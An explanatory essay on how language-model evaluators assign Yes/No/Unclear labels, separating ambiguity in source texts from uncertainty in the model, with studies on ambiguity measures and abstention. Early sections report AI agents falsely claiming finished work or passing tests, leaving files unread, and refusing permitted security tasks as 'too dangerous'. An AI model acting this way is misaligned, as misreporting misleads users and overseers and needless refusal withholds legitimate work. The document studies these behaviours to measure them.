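# Yes/No/Unclear labels from language-model evaluators: ambiguity in the text and uncertainty in the model

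## What a Yes/No/Unclear evaluation is

A Yes/No/Unclear evaluation is a way to estimate how common something is in a collection of texts too large for people to read. A large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) reads each text and answers one fixed question about it with Yes, No or Unclear, and the investigator counts the answers. If 300 of 1,000 customer emails get a Yes to "does the writer ask for a refund?", the investigator reports that about 30% of the emails ask for one.

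The model in this role is the *evaluator*, also called an LLM judge, annotator, autograder or scanner. The *source text* is whatever it reads, such as an email, a medical paper or the record of another AI system's work. The *rubric* is the written instruction that accompanies every source text. It contains the question, any definitions of its terms, and the permitted answers. Each answer is a *label*. The *prevalence* is the share of source texts that have the property. The share of Yes labels is only an estimate of the prevalence, because evaluators make mistakes.

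*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for documenting such evaluations, treats them as measurement in the social-science sense. An investigator starts with a concept such as honesty, fixes one definition of it, chooses an indicator (here the evaluator with its rubric) and obtains scores. The scores are valid if one can interpret them in terms of the definition. If the definition is vague, nobody can interpret the labels, even if the evaluator reads the text flawlessly.

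### From transcripts to a percentage

Many of these evaluations now concern AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop, use tools such as a command line or a web browser, and carry out a task over many steps. The full record of one attempt is a transcript. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to turn transcripts into counts, and its worked example shows why a language model is used to read them. Agents had done unexpectedly badly on a set of computer-security puzzles. The researchers read a few transcripts and found agents that declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. To learn how often this happened, they first searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search caught a few cases, but models word their refusals differently, and some clear refusals contained no obvious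 keyword. A language model can often recognise such refusals.

An investigator can write an evaluator in a few lines of code. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives a complete one in its documentation for Inspect Scout, the software in that example. The code specifies a question and an answer type. The question is whether the transcript contains signs that a misconfigured environment kept the agent from completing its task, and the answer type is "boolean", which allows only yes or no.

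Dividing the number of Yes labels by the total number of labels gives an estimate of *prevalence*. *Wink* (2026), a study of misbehaviour in coding agents, used a yes/no evaluator for each kind of misbehaviour and required at least 80% of each evaluator's Yes labels to be correct. The evaluators ran on a tenth of a product's daily traffic, about 8,000 agent runs. The study estimated the overall prevalence of misbehaviour at around 29% in a stored set of 42,920 runs from real user sessions.

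Investigators may read a transcript to check whether the agent told the truth about its own work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked" when success depends only on whether the airline's database holds a reservation. What an agent reports can often differ from what it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent misleadingly claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%).

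In a hypothetical study, an investigator has 1,000 transcripts of agents working on programming tasks. The rubric consists of the question "did the agent misreport its results?" and the three permitted labels, without definitions. The evaluator labels 120 transcripts Yes, 680 No and 200 Unclear.

### Why designers add a third label

An evaluator that can answer only Yes or No must choose one for every transcript, even one that breaks off before the tests finish. Its label for the incomplete transcript looks the same as a label based on good evidence. Anthropic advises designers to "give the LLM a way out", such as an instruction to return "Unknown" when it lacks enough information, so that it does not invent an answer.

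Human readers also need an "unclear" option. In a separate collection of 395 claims that users had disputed, Yang and colleagues left 56 unresolved because the records did not establish the state of the work. To call a claim unfaithful, they required either evidence against it or an assertion that went beyond what the records supported. The absence of a test was not enough. With only two labels, they would have had to count missing evidence either for or against a claim.

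The Unclear label also saves people a lot of reading, because they can review only the texts given that label and leave the rest to the model. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) recommends this kind of targeted human review for any response with a low confidence score.

These purposes call for slightly different labels. To keep guesses out of the count, an investigator needs a label for texts that contain no answer. If the goal is to use experts' time well, the label should mark texts that the model can't judge but an expert could. A transcript with the crucial page missing doesn't belong in that group, because an expert couldn't judge it either.

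### Incompatible definitions

Existing schemes have gone in different directions here, often under the same word.

In medicine, the third label describes the text being reviewed. *QUADAS-2* is a 2011 checklist for judging how far to trust studies of diagnostic tests. The reviewer answers questions with yes, no or unclear, such as whether the study enrolled a consecutive or random sample of patients, and then rates the risk of bias as low, high or unclear. The background document restricts the "unclear" rating to cases where "insufficient data are reported to permit a judgment". There is no label for a reviewer who is tired or has never understood the statistics, and who is instead expected to look it up or ask a colleague.

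Rutjes (2025), in *QUADAS-3*, reports that the revised tool replaces "unclear" with "no information" as an answer to the questions, and also lets reviewers answer "probably yes" or "probably no". The new version appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in February 2026, according to the University of Bristol. Unlike "unclear", "no information" specifies why the reviewer could not answer the question.

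Even so, how much information a text contains depends partly on what background knowledge the reader is allowed to use. Cochrane's *RoB 2.0 guidance cribsheet 2019*, which covers randomised trials, uses the same kind of answers. One question is how the researchers generated the random sequence that assigns patients to treatments. If a paper reports only that the trial was randomised, the reviewer answers "No information". But if an experienced trials unit ran a large trial and published it in a journal with strict word limits, the reviewer will probably answer "Probably yes". Neither paper describes how the sequence was generated, but in the second case the guidance lets the reviewer rely on knowledge of how such units work.

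A text can also be unclear because it contradicts itself. *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* (Leucuța, Urda-Cîmpean and colleagues, 2025), which gave the checklist to four language models, describes a paper that called its sample "convenience" (whichever patients were easiest to recruit) in one place and "consecutive" (every eligible patient in turn) in another. The human experts held that nobody could determine the design from that paper. "Insufficient data" fits this case only loosely, because the information was contradictory rather than missing.

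UQLM, a software toolkit that Bouchard and Chauhan released with their paper, takes the opposite approach. Its ternary judge, which follows a proposal by Chen and Mueller from 2023, shows a language model a question with a proposed answer and demands one of three replies: "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure". The software converts the reply to a number J:

- J = 1 if the model states that the answer is correct
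- J = 0.5 if the model states that it is uncertain
- J = 0 if the model states that the answer is incorrect

The Unclear label describes the judge's uncertainty. For example, a minor painter's birth year is settled, so a judge that is unsure of it lacks that information.

What happens next to the 0.5 matters too. UQLM treats J as a confidence score, and the user flags an answer as a probable hallucination (fluent but false content) when its score falls below a chosen threshold. With this judge alone there are only three possible scores, so the exact threshold hardly matters. Any threshold above 0 and up to 0.5 lets the "not sure" answers through together with the correct ones, and any higher threshold, up to 1, flags them together with the incorrect ones. The third label is gone by the time anyone acts on it. (Bouchard and Chauhan can also average J with other confidence scores, in which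 case it shifts the total by degrees.)

The toolkit's documentation gives the middle score more than one meaning. *Ternary Judge (True/False/Uncertain)*, a page from CVS Health, where the toolkit originated, uses the same formula but describes the middle score as "useful for ambiguous cases" in its list of advantages. A question with two defensible answers and a question about a date the model has never learned would both get 0.5.

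Other schemes tie the third option to confidence more directly. A prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) tells the model to reply "I don't know" if it truly does not know, and then to give its best guess anyway. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) includes a prompt that has the model answer first and then add "I am sure" or "I am unsure". Both prompts are for models that answer questions, but an evaluator's rubric could use the same wording. Because the model gives an answer even when it is unsure, the investigator still learns which answer it leans toward, which a plain Unclear would not show.

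*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) includes a logic-puzzle prompt that requires the model to decide whether a hypothesis is "true, false, or uncertain given the premises". Here "uncertain" means that the premises neither prove nor refute the hypothesis. A good reasoner can be certain that this label is correct, in which case it should report that it is sure when given the "I am unsure" prompt for the same puzzle.

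The share of Unclear labels means little without the rubric, and even the rubric may not help. Anthropic's advice to return "Unknown" when the model "doesn't have enough information" is sensible, but the information could be missing from the transcript or from the model's knowledge. Most Yes/No/Unclear rubrics use one label for both cases, though a few designers have split it. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026), for example, has "data uncertain" and "model uncertain" as separate answers.

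### Text ambiguity and model uncertainty

*Text ambiguity* is the condition in which the source text and the rubric together leave more than one label defensible to a careful, competent reader. Suppose one of the 1,000 invented transcripts ends like this:

> Of the 48 tests found in the final run, 46 passed, none failed, and 2 were skipped. The agent told the user, "The login fix is done and all tests pass."

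Suppose two readers are asked whether an agent misreported its results. One answers Yes because two of the tests never ran, and the other answers No because nothing failed and programmers routinely describe results this way. Neither has overlooked anything. They disagree because the rubric has no rule about skipped tests, so reading more carefully would not settle the question.

*Model uncertainty* is the evaluator's failure to settle on a label that the source text and rubric do determine. A second transcript contains these lines, scattered among several hundred others:

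> In the test run at step 112, 48 tests pass and none fail. At step 431, the agent edits the login module. In the test run at step 432, 45 pass and 3 fail. At step 433, the agent tells the user, "The login fix is done and all 48 tests pass on the final version."

The answer is Yes on any ordinary understanding of "misreport", because the final version failed three tests. But an evaluator may see two test runs with different results, fail to work out which belongs to the final version, and return Unclear. A sensible evaluator might give the first transcript the same label.

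Statisticians draw a closely related distinction between *aleatoric* uncertainty, which remains however much the labeller learns, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which more knowledge would remove. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, applies these terms to evaluators. The aleatoric part is real disagreement among experts about how to label an item, and the epistemic part is the evaluator's ignorance of how the experts' labels divide. Collecting more labels reduces only the epistemic part.

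Lail tested the idea on dice, whose true probabilities are known exactly. A language model predicted the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from descriptions, only some of which were informative. A statistical model then combined each prediction with up to ten actual rolls. With more rolls, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which concerns how the die is loaded, fell from 0.190 to 0.052. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the randomness of the roll itself, stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true figure of 0.892.

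Text ambiguity and model uncertainty correspond closely, but not exactly, to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Lail counts any variation in the experts' labels as aleatoric, including the variation that arises when one expert would answer differently on another day, whereas text ambiguity concerns only labels that a careful reader could defend. Aleatoric uncertainty is also permanent only while the text and the rubric stay the same. Adding the sentence "a skipped test does not count as a pass" to the rubric would make the first transcript a plain Yes.

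A transcript can be ambiguous, and an evaluator can also be wrong about how people read it. Suppose that seven in ten careful readers would answer No to the first transcript and three would answer Yes. An evaluator that predicts this split has made no error by Lail's measure, although it has not arrived at a single answer. An evaluator that predicts nine Yes answers for every No is badly mistaken about how people read the transcript.

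## What makes a text ambiguous

The invented transcript with two skipped tests is ambiguous because its rubric has no rule about skipped tests. Other texts are ambiguous for different reasons, and an investigator needs to identify the cause because a missing page, for example, needs a different fix from a missing definition.

### Five sources of ambiguity

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) separates ambiguity from vagueness. It calls a task ambiguous if the task provides too little information to identify a single interpretation, and vague if the task doesn't make clear where to draw the line. Either condition can leave an item with more than one correct answer. Text ambiguity in the broad sense includes both, and in practice it helps to divide it further.

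Sometimes a phrase has two readings, and nothing in the sentence favours one over the other. Guerdan and colleagues imagine raters who must decide whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may know the word as an affectionate name for fans of the Green Bay Packers, a football team, and answer No. A Dutch rater may know it as a slur from the Second World War and answer Yes.

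Other texts are clearly worded but lack the information a coder is looking for. *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* (Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which coders recorded who the writer of each text expected to win an election. In one tweet about the 2016 US election, the data journalist Nate Silver criticised Democrats who thought it naive to believe that Trump could lose. Silver may have been forecasting a Trump defeat, or only pointing out that either candidate could win. The tweet fits both readings because he was criticising an attitude and didn't need to give a forecast. Writers routinely leave out information their readers don't need, and coders often ask about that information.

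A word with a vague boundary causes a different problem, because more information may not help. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, studied a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. In one item, a speaker complains that a venue is "not large enough" and recalls that "they squeezed about forty thousand people in there". Three of five annotators answered that it follows that the venue doesn't hold many people, and two answered that this contradicts what the speaker said. They all knew the number, but they had no agreed standard for "many".

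Evidence inside a text can also conflict. Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, note that a patient's discharge time may differ between the doctor's note, the nurse's note and the billing record. Suppose the question is whether a patient was discharged before 3 p.m., and the doctor wrote 2:10 and the nurse 4:40. Both entries are clear, but the answer is Yes if the reader trusts the doctor and No if the reader trusts the nurse.

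Finally, the rubric may have no rule for the case. Another of Jiang and de Marneffe's items concerns people who cannot restrict the timing of a product's release "after it is issued". Annotators had to judge the sentence "They cannot restrict timing of the release of the product." That is true after the product is issued, but the text leaves open whether they can restrict the timing before then. The task guidelines did not specify which time to consider.

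These sources of ambiguity overlap. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), which deals with toxic online comments, classes missing context as a special case of an incomplete rubric. This makes some sense, because adding one sentence to the rubric ("use the time in the nurse's note") would settle the discharge question without any change to the record. Scholars also disagree about whether vagueness is a kind of ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) separates the two. "Bat" is ambiguous because it has two distinct meanings, whereas "bald" is vague because it has one meaning with some borderline cases. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* counts a vague word as ambiguous between its many possible precise versions. It also reports that when people decide whether an elevator is a vehicle, they disagree with one another and contradict their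 own earlier answers. A reader who changes a label on a second reading may therefore have met a borderline case rather than been careless.

### When readers agree anyway

Readers often agree on how to label an ambiguous text. Jiang and de Marneffe examined 450 items, each labelled by 100 people, for features that could lead readers to different answers. At least 80 of the 100 readers still chose the same label for 18% of the 124 items in which the meaning of a word was at issue, and for a quarter of the 12 items that depended on an unspecified time. For the product-release item, 90 readers chose the same label. Agreement therefore shows which reading people prefer, but is weaker evidence that no other reading was defensible.

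Readers can also disagree about what follows from a sentence when they understand it the same way. In another item, a speaker calls something absurd and "Sir James nodded again". Asked whether it follows that Sir James thinks it absurd, 63 readers said yes and 35 said the text leaves it open. A nod makes agreement likely, and the readers may differ over how likely something must be before they accept it. Jiang and de Marneffe contrast this uncertainty about the world with uncertainty about how to interpret a sentence. A rubric can handle such cases by stating how much inference it allows, as the Cochrane guidance does with its "probably yes".

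### Response sets and forced choice

A reader who sees two defensible answers can report both only if the instructions allow it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, describe what happens when they don't. A reader's *response set* for an item contains every option that the reader considers reasonable. With the options Yes and No there are three possible response sets:

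- {Yes}
- {No}
- {Yes, No}

*Forced choice* is an instruction to pick exactly one option. If the only options are Yes and No, a reader who finds both answers reasonable must still pick one, and the investigator cannot distinguish that label from the label of someone who saw only one reasonable answer.

The loss is easy to express in symbols. Let a be the share of readers whose response set is {Yes}, b the share with {No}, and c the share with {Yes, No}, so that a + b + c = 1. Let f be the probability that a reader with {Yes, No} picks Yes when forced to choose. Then:

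- share of Yes labels = a + f × c
- share of No labels = b + (1 − f) × c

Suppose that 40% of the labels for an item are Yes. Perhaps 40% of readers accept only Yes and 60% accept only No. But perhaps 10% accept only Yes, 30% accept only No, and the other 60% accept both and toss a coin, which gives 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.40. The labels are identical, although 40% of readers consider Yes reasonable in one case and 70% do in the other. Infinitely many other combinations fit too, even if the investigator knows f. (Guerdan and colleagues also found that this can lead investigators to choose the wrong evaluator.)

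Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model, an investigator can recover the share of each response set from forced choices if and only if the task is *fully specified*, meaning that it has as many options as response sets. For a Yes/No question, they recommend adding a third option, "Maybe", with an instruction to select it whenever both Yes and No are reasonable.

The instruction matters as much as the Maybe option. Without it, three options allow seven response sets, including {Yes, Maybe} and {No, Maybe}. A reader with slight doubts might consider both Yes and Maybe acceptable, and a forced choice would again hide that. With the instruction, {Yes} leads to Yes, {No} to No and {Yes, No} to Maybe, so the forced choice loses no information. An Unclear label that a rubric introduces with "if you are not sure" doesn't achieve this, because a careful reader of the skipped-tests transcript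 can be entirely sure that both answers are defensible.

One reader's response set can still be too narrow. The American and the Dutch rater may each see only one reading of "Cheesehead", so their response sets are {No} and {Yes} respectively. Guerdan and colleagues' 2024 paper therefore also defines a *valid response set* for each item, containing every answer that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation of the instructions. For "Cheesehead" this set is {Yes, No}, although neither rater would have chosen "Maybe".

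### Ambiguity as a number

The set {Yes, No} covers two different situations. In one, the text gives good reasons for both answers, as the skipped-tests transcript does. In the other, the text gives no reason for either answer but rules out neither, as when a transcript breaks off before the tests finish. Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, propose a measure that treats the two situations differently. It requires a panel of readers who can answer Yes, No or "can't solve".

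Their definition is a probability. Draw one reader at random from the panel. If that reader answered "can't solve", the draw counts towards ambiguity. If not, draw a second reader from among those who gave a proper answer, and count the draw towards ambiguity if the two answers differ. Let u be the share of "can't solve" answers, and let p and r be the shares of Yes and No among the remaining answers, so that p + r = 1. The measure is:

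ambiguity = u + (1 − u) × (1 − p² − r²)

The term 1 − p² − r² is the probability that two readers who both gave a proper answer disagree. If every reader answers "can't solve", p and r are undefined, and Klugmann and Kondermann set the ambiguity to 1.

If readers split evenly between Yes and No, then u = 0 and p = r = 0.5, so the ambiguity is 0 + 1 × (1 − 0.25 − 0.25) = 0.5. If half the readers answer "can't solve" and the rest all answer Yes, then u = 0.5, p = 1 and r = 0, and the ambiguity is again 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0.5. If the rest split evenly between Yes and No instead, the ambiguity rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

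Some readers may find it odd that an even split scores only 0.5. Klugmann and Kondermann therefore offer a version that rescales the disagreement term so that an even split reaches the maximum. With two proper answers, this means doubling the term.

| Yes | No | Can't solve | Ambiguity | Modified version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
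| 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows how the score treats "can't solve" differently from other labels. An ordinary index of disagreement would count it as one more label and give a unanimous panel a score of 0. Here a unanimous "can't solve" gets the highest possible score, which is sensible because the readers agree that there is no answer. But different panels can get the same score. The original version gives 0.5 both to an even split and to an item that half the panel labels "can't solve", and the modified version gives 1 to three different panels. Investigators who want to know why an item is ambiguous therefore have to report u separately.

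Small panels also make items look clearer than they are. If the population of readers would split evenly on an item, its true ambiguity is 0.5. Two randomly chosen readers will agree half the time, which gives an estimate of 0, and disagree half the time, which gives 0.5. The average estimate is therefore 0.25, half the true value. With 20 readers, the average is 0.475. Klugmann and Kondermann prove that this simple estimate never exceeds the true ambiguity on average. They also provide Bayesian methods, which update a prior assumption with the panel's answers to produce a range of plausible values.

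A more serious limitation is that the measure gives every reader's answer the same weight. A "can't solve" from someone who noticed the missing page counts as much as one from someone who didn't understand the question, and a careless Yes raises the score as much as a well-argued one. The score therefore reflects the text's ambiguity only to the extent that the panel was careful and competent.

### Ambiguity and accuracy in a heart registry

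US hospitals report details of heart procedures to national registries, and trained staff called abstractors answer the registries' questions from patients' records. Matheson and colleagues studied whether language models do worse on the more ambiguous questions, and distinguished two types of ambiguity. *Documentation ambiguity* arises when notes in the record are inconsistent or contradictory. *Clinical ambiguity* arises when the question has several defensible interpretations, even if the notes are clear.

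A pilot study with three patients examined ambiguity in their documentation. For each question, a model listed every document that might contain the answer and judged whether it could answer from that document. Questions about medical history and risk factors had 89 candidate documents on average, of which the model judged 42% usable. Questions about laboratory results had 25, of which it judged 79% usable. Because the model made these judgements itself, a low percentage could mean that the notes were unclear or that the model read them badly.

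The main study, at a second hospital, was about clinical ambiguity. It covered 232 questions and 25 patients, for 4,214 answers. Two certified abstractors answered every question independently and resolved their differences by discussion. Before seeing any model output, they also sorted the questions into six categories by the ambiguity and clinical reasoning involved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the more complex questions and Claude Haiku 3.5 the simpler ones. To limit the influence of documentation, the researchers gave the models only the types of document that abstractors had selected for each question. They told the models to answer when confident and otherwise decline.

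For the 157 questions with at least 20 answers each, accuracy fell steadily from the simplest category to the most complex:

| Category | Questions | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Medication given or event occurred | 62 | 96.1% |
| Condition present or absent | 41 | 94.9% |
| Administrative details | 18 | 93.7% |
| Laboratory and physiological values | 10 | 90.1% |
| Clinical interpretation | 22 | 76.6% |
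| Timing of events | 4 | 62.0% |

Some of the worst results seem to come from familiar sources of ambiguity. The models got the patient's arrival time right in only 20% of cases, and the evidence for it is in a triage note, an ambulance handover and a nursing record that may conflict. They scored 56% on whether the patient had "cardiovascular instability", for which clinicians use different thresholds. Yet they declined to answer only 0.2% of the time in the simplest category and 4.9% in the timing category, where more than a third of the answers were wrong.

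The human answers suggest that ambiguity did not cause the errors. The two abstractors agreed on about 98% of questions before any discussion. When two trained people independently reach the same answer, the record and the question probably determine it, and a model that gives a different one has made a mistake. Matheson and colleagues also lean towards this explanation, suggesting that the difficult questions require a reader to reconcile several documents, which the abstractors could usually do.

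The 98% agreement doesn't rule out frequent disagreement about timing. Two per cent of 4,214 is about 84 disagreements, and the four timing questions account for at most 100 answers. In principle, nearly all the disagreements could have concerned timing, and nobody recorded agreement by category. The timing average is also unreliable because it comes from four questions with scores between 20% and 88%. The six categories rank questions by both ambiguity and reasoning, so the results are better evidence that models struggle with hard questions than that they struggle with ambiguous ones. Two of the study's four authors work for Carta Healthcare, the company that conducted it, and the other two advise the company.

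### Ambiguous for whom?

Some scholars would deny that a text can be ambiguous in itself. Klaus Krippendorff, a theorist of content analysis (the systematic coding of texts into categories), calls it "a major epistemological mistake" to assume that texts have inherent meanings. AcaWiki's *Content analysis*, a summary of his textbook on the method, quotes the claim that texts have no "reader-independent" qualities. If a text has meaning only when somebody reads it, its ambiguity must depend on who is reading and what they have been told to look for.

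In the "Cheesehead" example, the ambiguity score for the same sentence depends on who labels it. A panel of Packers fans would unanimously answer No, and Klugmann and Kondermann's measure would give an ambiguity of 0. A panel of Dutch readers who know only the slur would unanimously answer Yes, which also gives 0. An equal mix of the two groups would give 0.5.

Baden and colleagues accept that meaning arises in reading, but still defend ambiguity as a property of the text. They argue that some disagreement is replicable. A tired coder makes scattered mistakes and a biased coder leans the same way on every text, but an ambiguous text produces the same split when new coders read it. An investigator can check this by giving the same texts to many coders and measuring how well the identity of the text predicts disagreement. If a second panel divides over the Silver tweet much as the first did,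 the tweet itself is part of the cause.

Pointing to replicable disagreement is a good reply to anyone who infers from Krippendorff's view that ambiguity is a matter of whim. But as a definition of ambiguity, replicable disagreement is too broad and depends too much on the rubric. It is too broad because people can share a mistake. In one of Jiang and de Marneffe's items, a text reports that something "sounds convincing" when some townsfolk say it. Of 100 readers, 68 accepted that the townsfolk think it sounds convincing, although the text doesn't mention whose opinion it is. Jiang and de Marneffe attribute such answers to a habit of accepting a sentence that repeats the words of the original. A new panel would probably divide in much the same way, but that would not make the majority's answer defensible.

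One of Baden and colleagues' examples shows how ambiguity can depend on the rubric. The politician Stacey Abrams tweeted that Trump "will likely not win". Coders could correctly record this as either a likely defeat or an unlikely victory. The team then added a rule that attached the "not" to the probability, which made "unlikely victory" the only correct entry. The tweet's meaning was clear, and the ambiguity came entirely from the coding scheme. Clearer instructions can often raise agreement between coders, but Baden and colleagues warn that such rules add meaningless variation to the data, because two tweets that make the same prediction in slightly different words may now require different entries.

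A source text is ambiguous, relative to a rubric and a specified group of readers, if careful and competent members of the group could justify both Yes and No by pointing to the text and the rubric. Unclear means that both answers are open, so it does not count as a competing answer. Because the definition requires a justification, a mistake shared by many readers does not make a text ambiguous. A text can be ambiguous even if no readers disagree, and it remains ambiguous when 90 readers out of 100 prefer one of two defensible readings.

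Once an investigator has fixed the rubric and the group of readers, whether both answers can be justified is a matter of fact, and people can be wrong about it. The difficult part is deciding what those readers should know. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) examined why annotators had labelled the same names differently. In a sample of 200 disputed names in English, the assessors attributed 19 to ambiguity in the text. They found it hardest to tell whether context was missing from the text or from the annotator's background knowledge. An American who has never heard of the Dutch slur finds "Cheesehead" clear. Whether that is ignorance or a correct reading depends on whose reactions the study is about.

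The investigator makes that choice, and *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) recommends making it explicit. In a *descriptive* approach, the investigator wants to learn what different people believe, so a split among readers is a finding. In a *prescriptive* approach, readers apply one belief set out in the guidelines, and a split usually means that the guidelines need another rule. If a prescriptive rubric for the invented transcripts includes a rule about skipped tests, an evaluator that still returns Unclear for the skipped-tests transcript is wrong, because the text and the rubric determine the answer.

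## When Unclear comes from the model

An evaluator may return Unclear for a text that has a definite answer because it lacks the knowledge or reasoning ability to find it. It may also be unstable, giving Yes on one run and Unclear on the next. Or it may show the *option effect*, choosing Unclear because that label is available, even though it labels the same text correctly when it can answer only Yes or No.

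In one transcript, three tests failed on the final version and the agent reported that all 48 had passed. An evaluator might return Unclear here for several reasons, and the investigator can't tell which from the label alone. If the evaluator can't work out which test run came last, it needs replacing with a better one. If it usually answers Yes and sometimes returns Unclear, running it several times and taking the most common label would help. Repetition wouldn't help if it returns Unclear every time but answers Yes when only Yes and No are allowed.

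### Labels that change from run to run

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different labels. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes this instability from systematic bias (such as favouring whichever answer comes first), sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, and disagreement between models. To measure instability alone, a researcher has to repeat the question while keeping the model, the prompt and the source text fixed.

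*Rating Roulette* (2025) ran each evaluator three times. On MTBench, a set of chatbot answers, Qwen 3 was the most consistent evaluator, but it gave the same judgement in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.563 for Qwen 3, 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.265 for Llama 3.1. The usual target is 0.8. Consistency also depended on the question. When rating summaries, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 were stable on coherence but very unstable on fluency.

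Averages can hide this instability. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o Mini score 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, a small fraction of the gap between the best and worst systems tested. An Unclear share of 20% could be just as steady while many transcripts move in and out of the Unclear group between runs. That does little harm if the investigator only wants the share, but it matters a great deal if people will review the Unclear transcripts, because they would get a different set from each run.

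### Adding "Unknown" to questions that have answers

Ling, Liu and colleagues measured the option effect in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They used 1,000 logic items, half from FLD, a set of artificially generated deductions, and half from FOLIO, whose premises are in ordinary English. Each item gives some facts and a conclusion. The facts prove the conclusion in half the items and disprove it in the rest, so the correct answer is always True or False.

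Three models answered every item twice, first with only True and False available and then with "Unknown" as a third option ("Uncertain" in FOLIO). With the third option, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the items.

| Model | Items | Accuracy, two options | Accuracy, three options | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
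| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

The same change hardly affected multiple-choice exam questions in science, medicine and other subjects. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points, and no model chose "Unknown" for more than 7.4% of any set. The content of the questions seems to explain this difference better than their format, although Ling and colleagues describe it as a difference between formats. When they gave the logic items lettered options like an exam's (A for True, B for False, C for Unknown), the models abstained about as often as before. An exam question has a correct answer by convention, whereas "the facts don't settle it" is often the right reply to a question about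 what some facts prove. It can also be the right reply to a question about a transcript, so evaluators may well show the same effect, although the experiment didn't include transcripts.

Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with a random word, either "Triangular" or "Cerulean". Abstention changed by at most 6.2 points. One model's output described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". They conclude that the presence of an extra option, not its meaning, triggers abstention.

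That conclusion is too strong, because the instruction above the options still listed the possible verdicts on the hypothesis as "true, false, or undetermined". Anyone who read that and then saw the options True, False and Cerulean would guess that Cerulean stood for undetermined. The experiment shows that models infer the role of an oddly named option from its context. A test of whether a meaningless option attracts answers would also have to remove "undetermined" from the instruction.

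The wording also affects the main comparison. The two-option prompt presented the hypothesis as either true or false, which implies that the facts settle the matter. Some of the 19.8-point difference may come from the absence of that implication in the three-option prompt. This is still the relevant comparison for an investigator, because adding Unclear to a rubric also signals to the evaluator that some texts may have no answer.

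Instability explains only a minority of these abstentions. When retested three times on the items they had abstained on, the models chose "Unknown" all three times for 66.1% of them. If each model had abstained at random at its usual rate, the figure would have been 8.2%. Changing the order of the options changed the abstention rate by at most 4.1 points. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, from 0 to 2.0 changed it by at most 7.4 points. But these results don't separate the option effect from inability, because a model that can't solve an item will keep failing to solve it.

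On 600 further items for which "Unknown" was the correct answer, the models chose it more often, 85.1% of the time. Even so, the share of items they label "Unknown" is a poor estimate of the share that are unanswerable. If 100 of 1,000 items had no answer, then at these rates the models would label about 85 of them "Unknown", along with about 310 of the other 900. The "Unknown" share would be roughly 40% when the true figure is 10%.

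### Did the models have the answer before they abstained?

Ling and colleagues argue that a model often reaches the correct answer and then overrides it at the last stage. One piece of evidence comes from a separate, smaller model that classified the reasoning written before each answer as supporting True, False or neither. Adding "Unknown" as an option seems to have harmed the final answers much more than the reasoning. Accuracy fell from 79.4% to 59.5%, while the share of cases in which the smaller model failed to recover the correct answer from the reasoning rose only from 34.4% to 37.0%.

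For the abstained items alone, by contrast, the reasoning supported the correct answer in 40.6% of cases and the opposite answer in 37.4%. When it supported either answer, it supported the correct one 52.0% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Ling and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this result can't establish that the answer was preserved.

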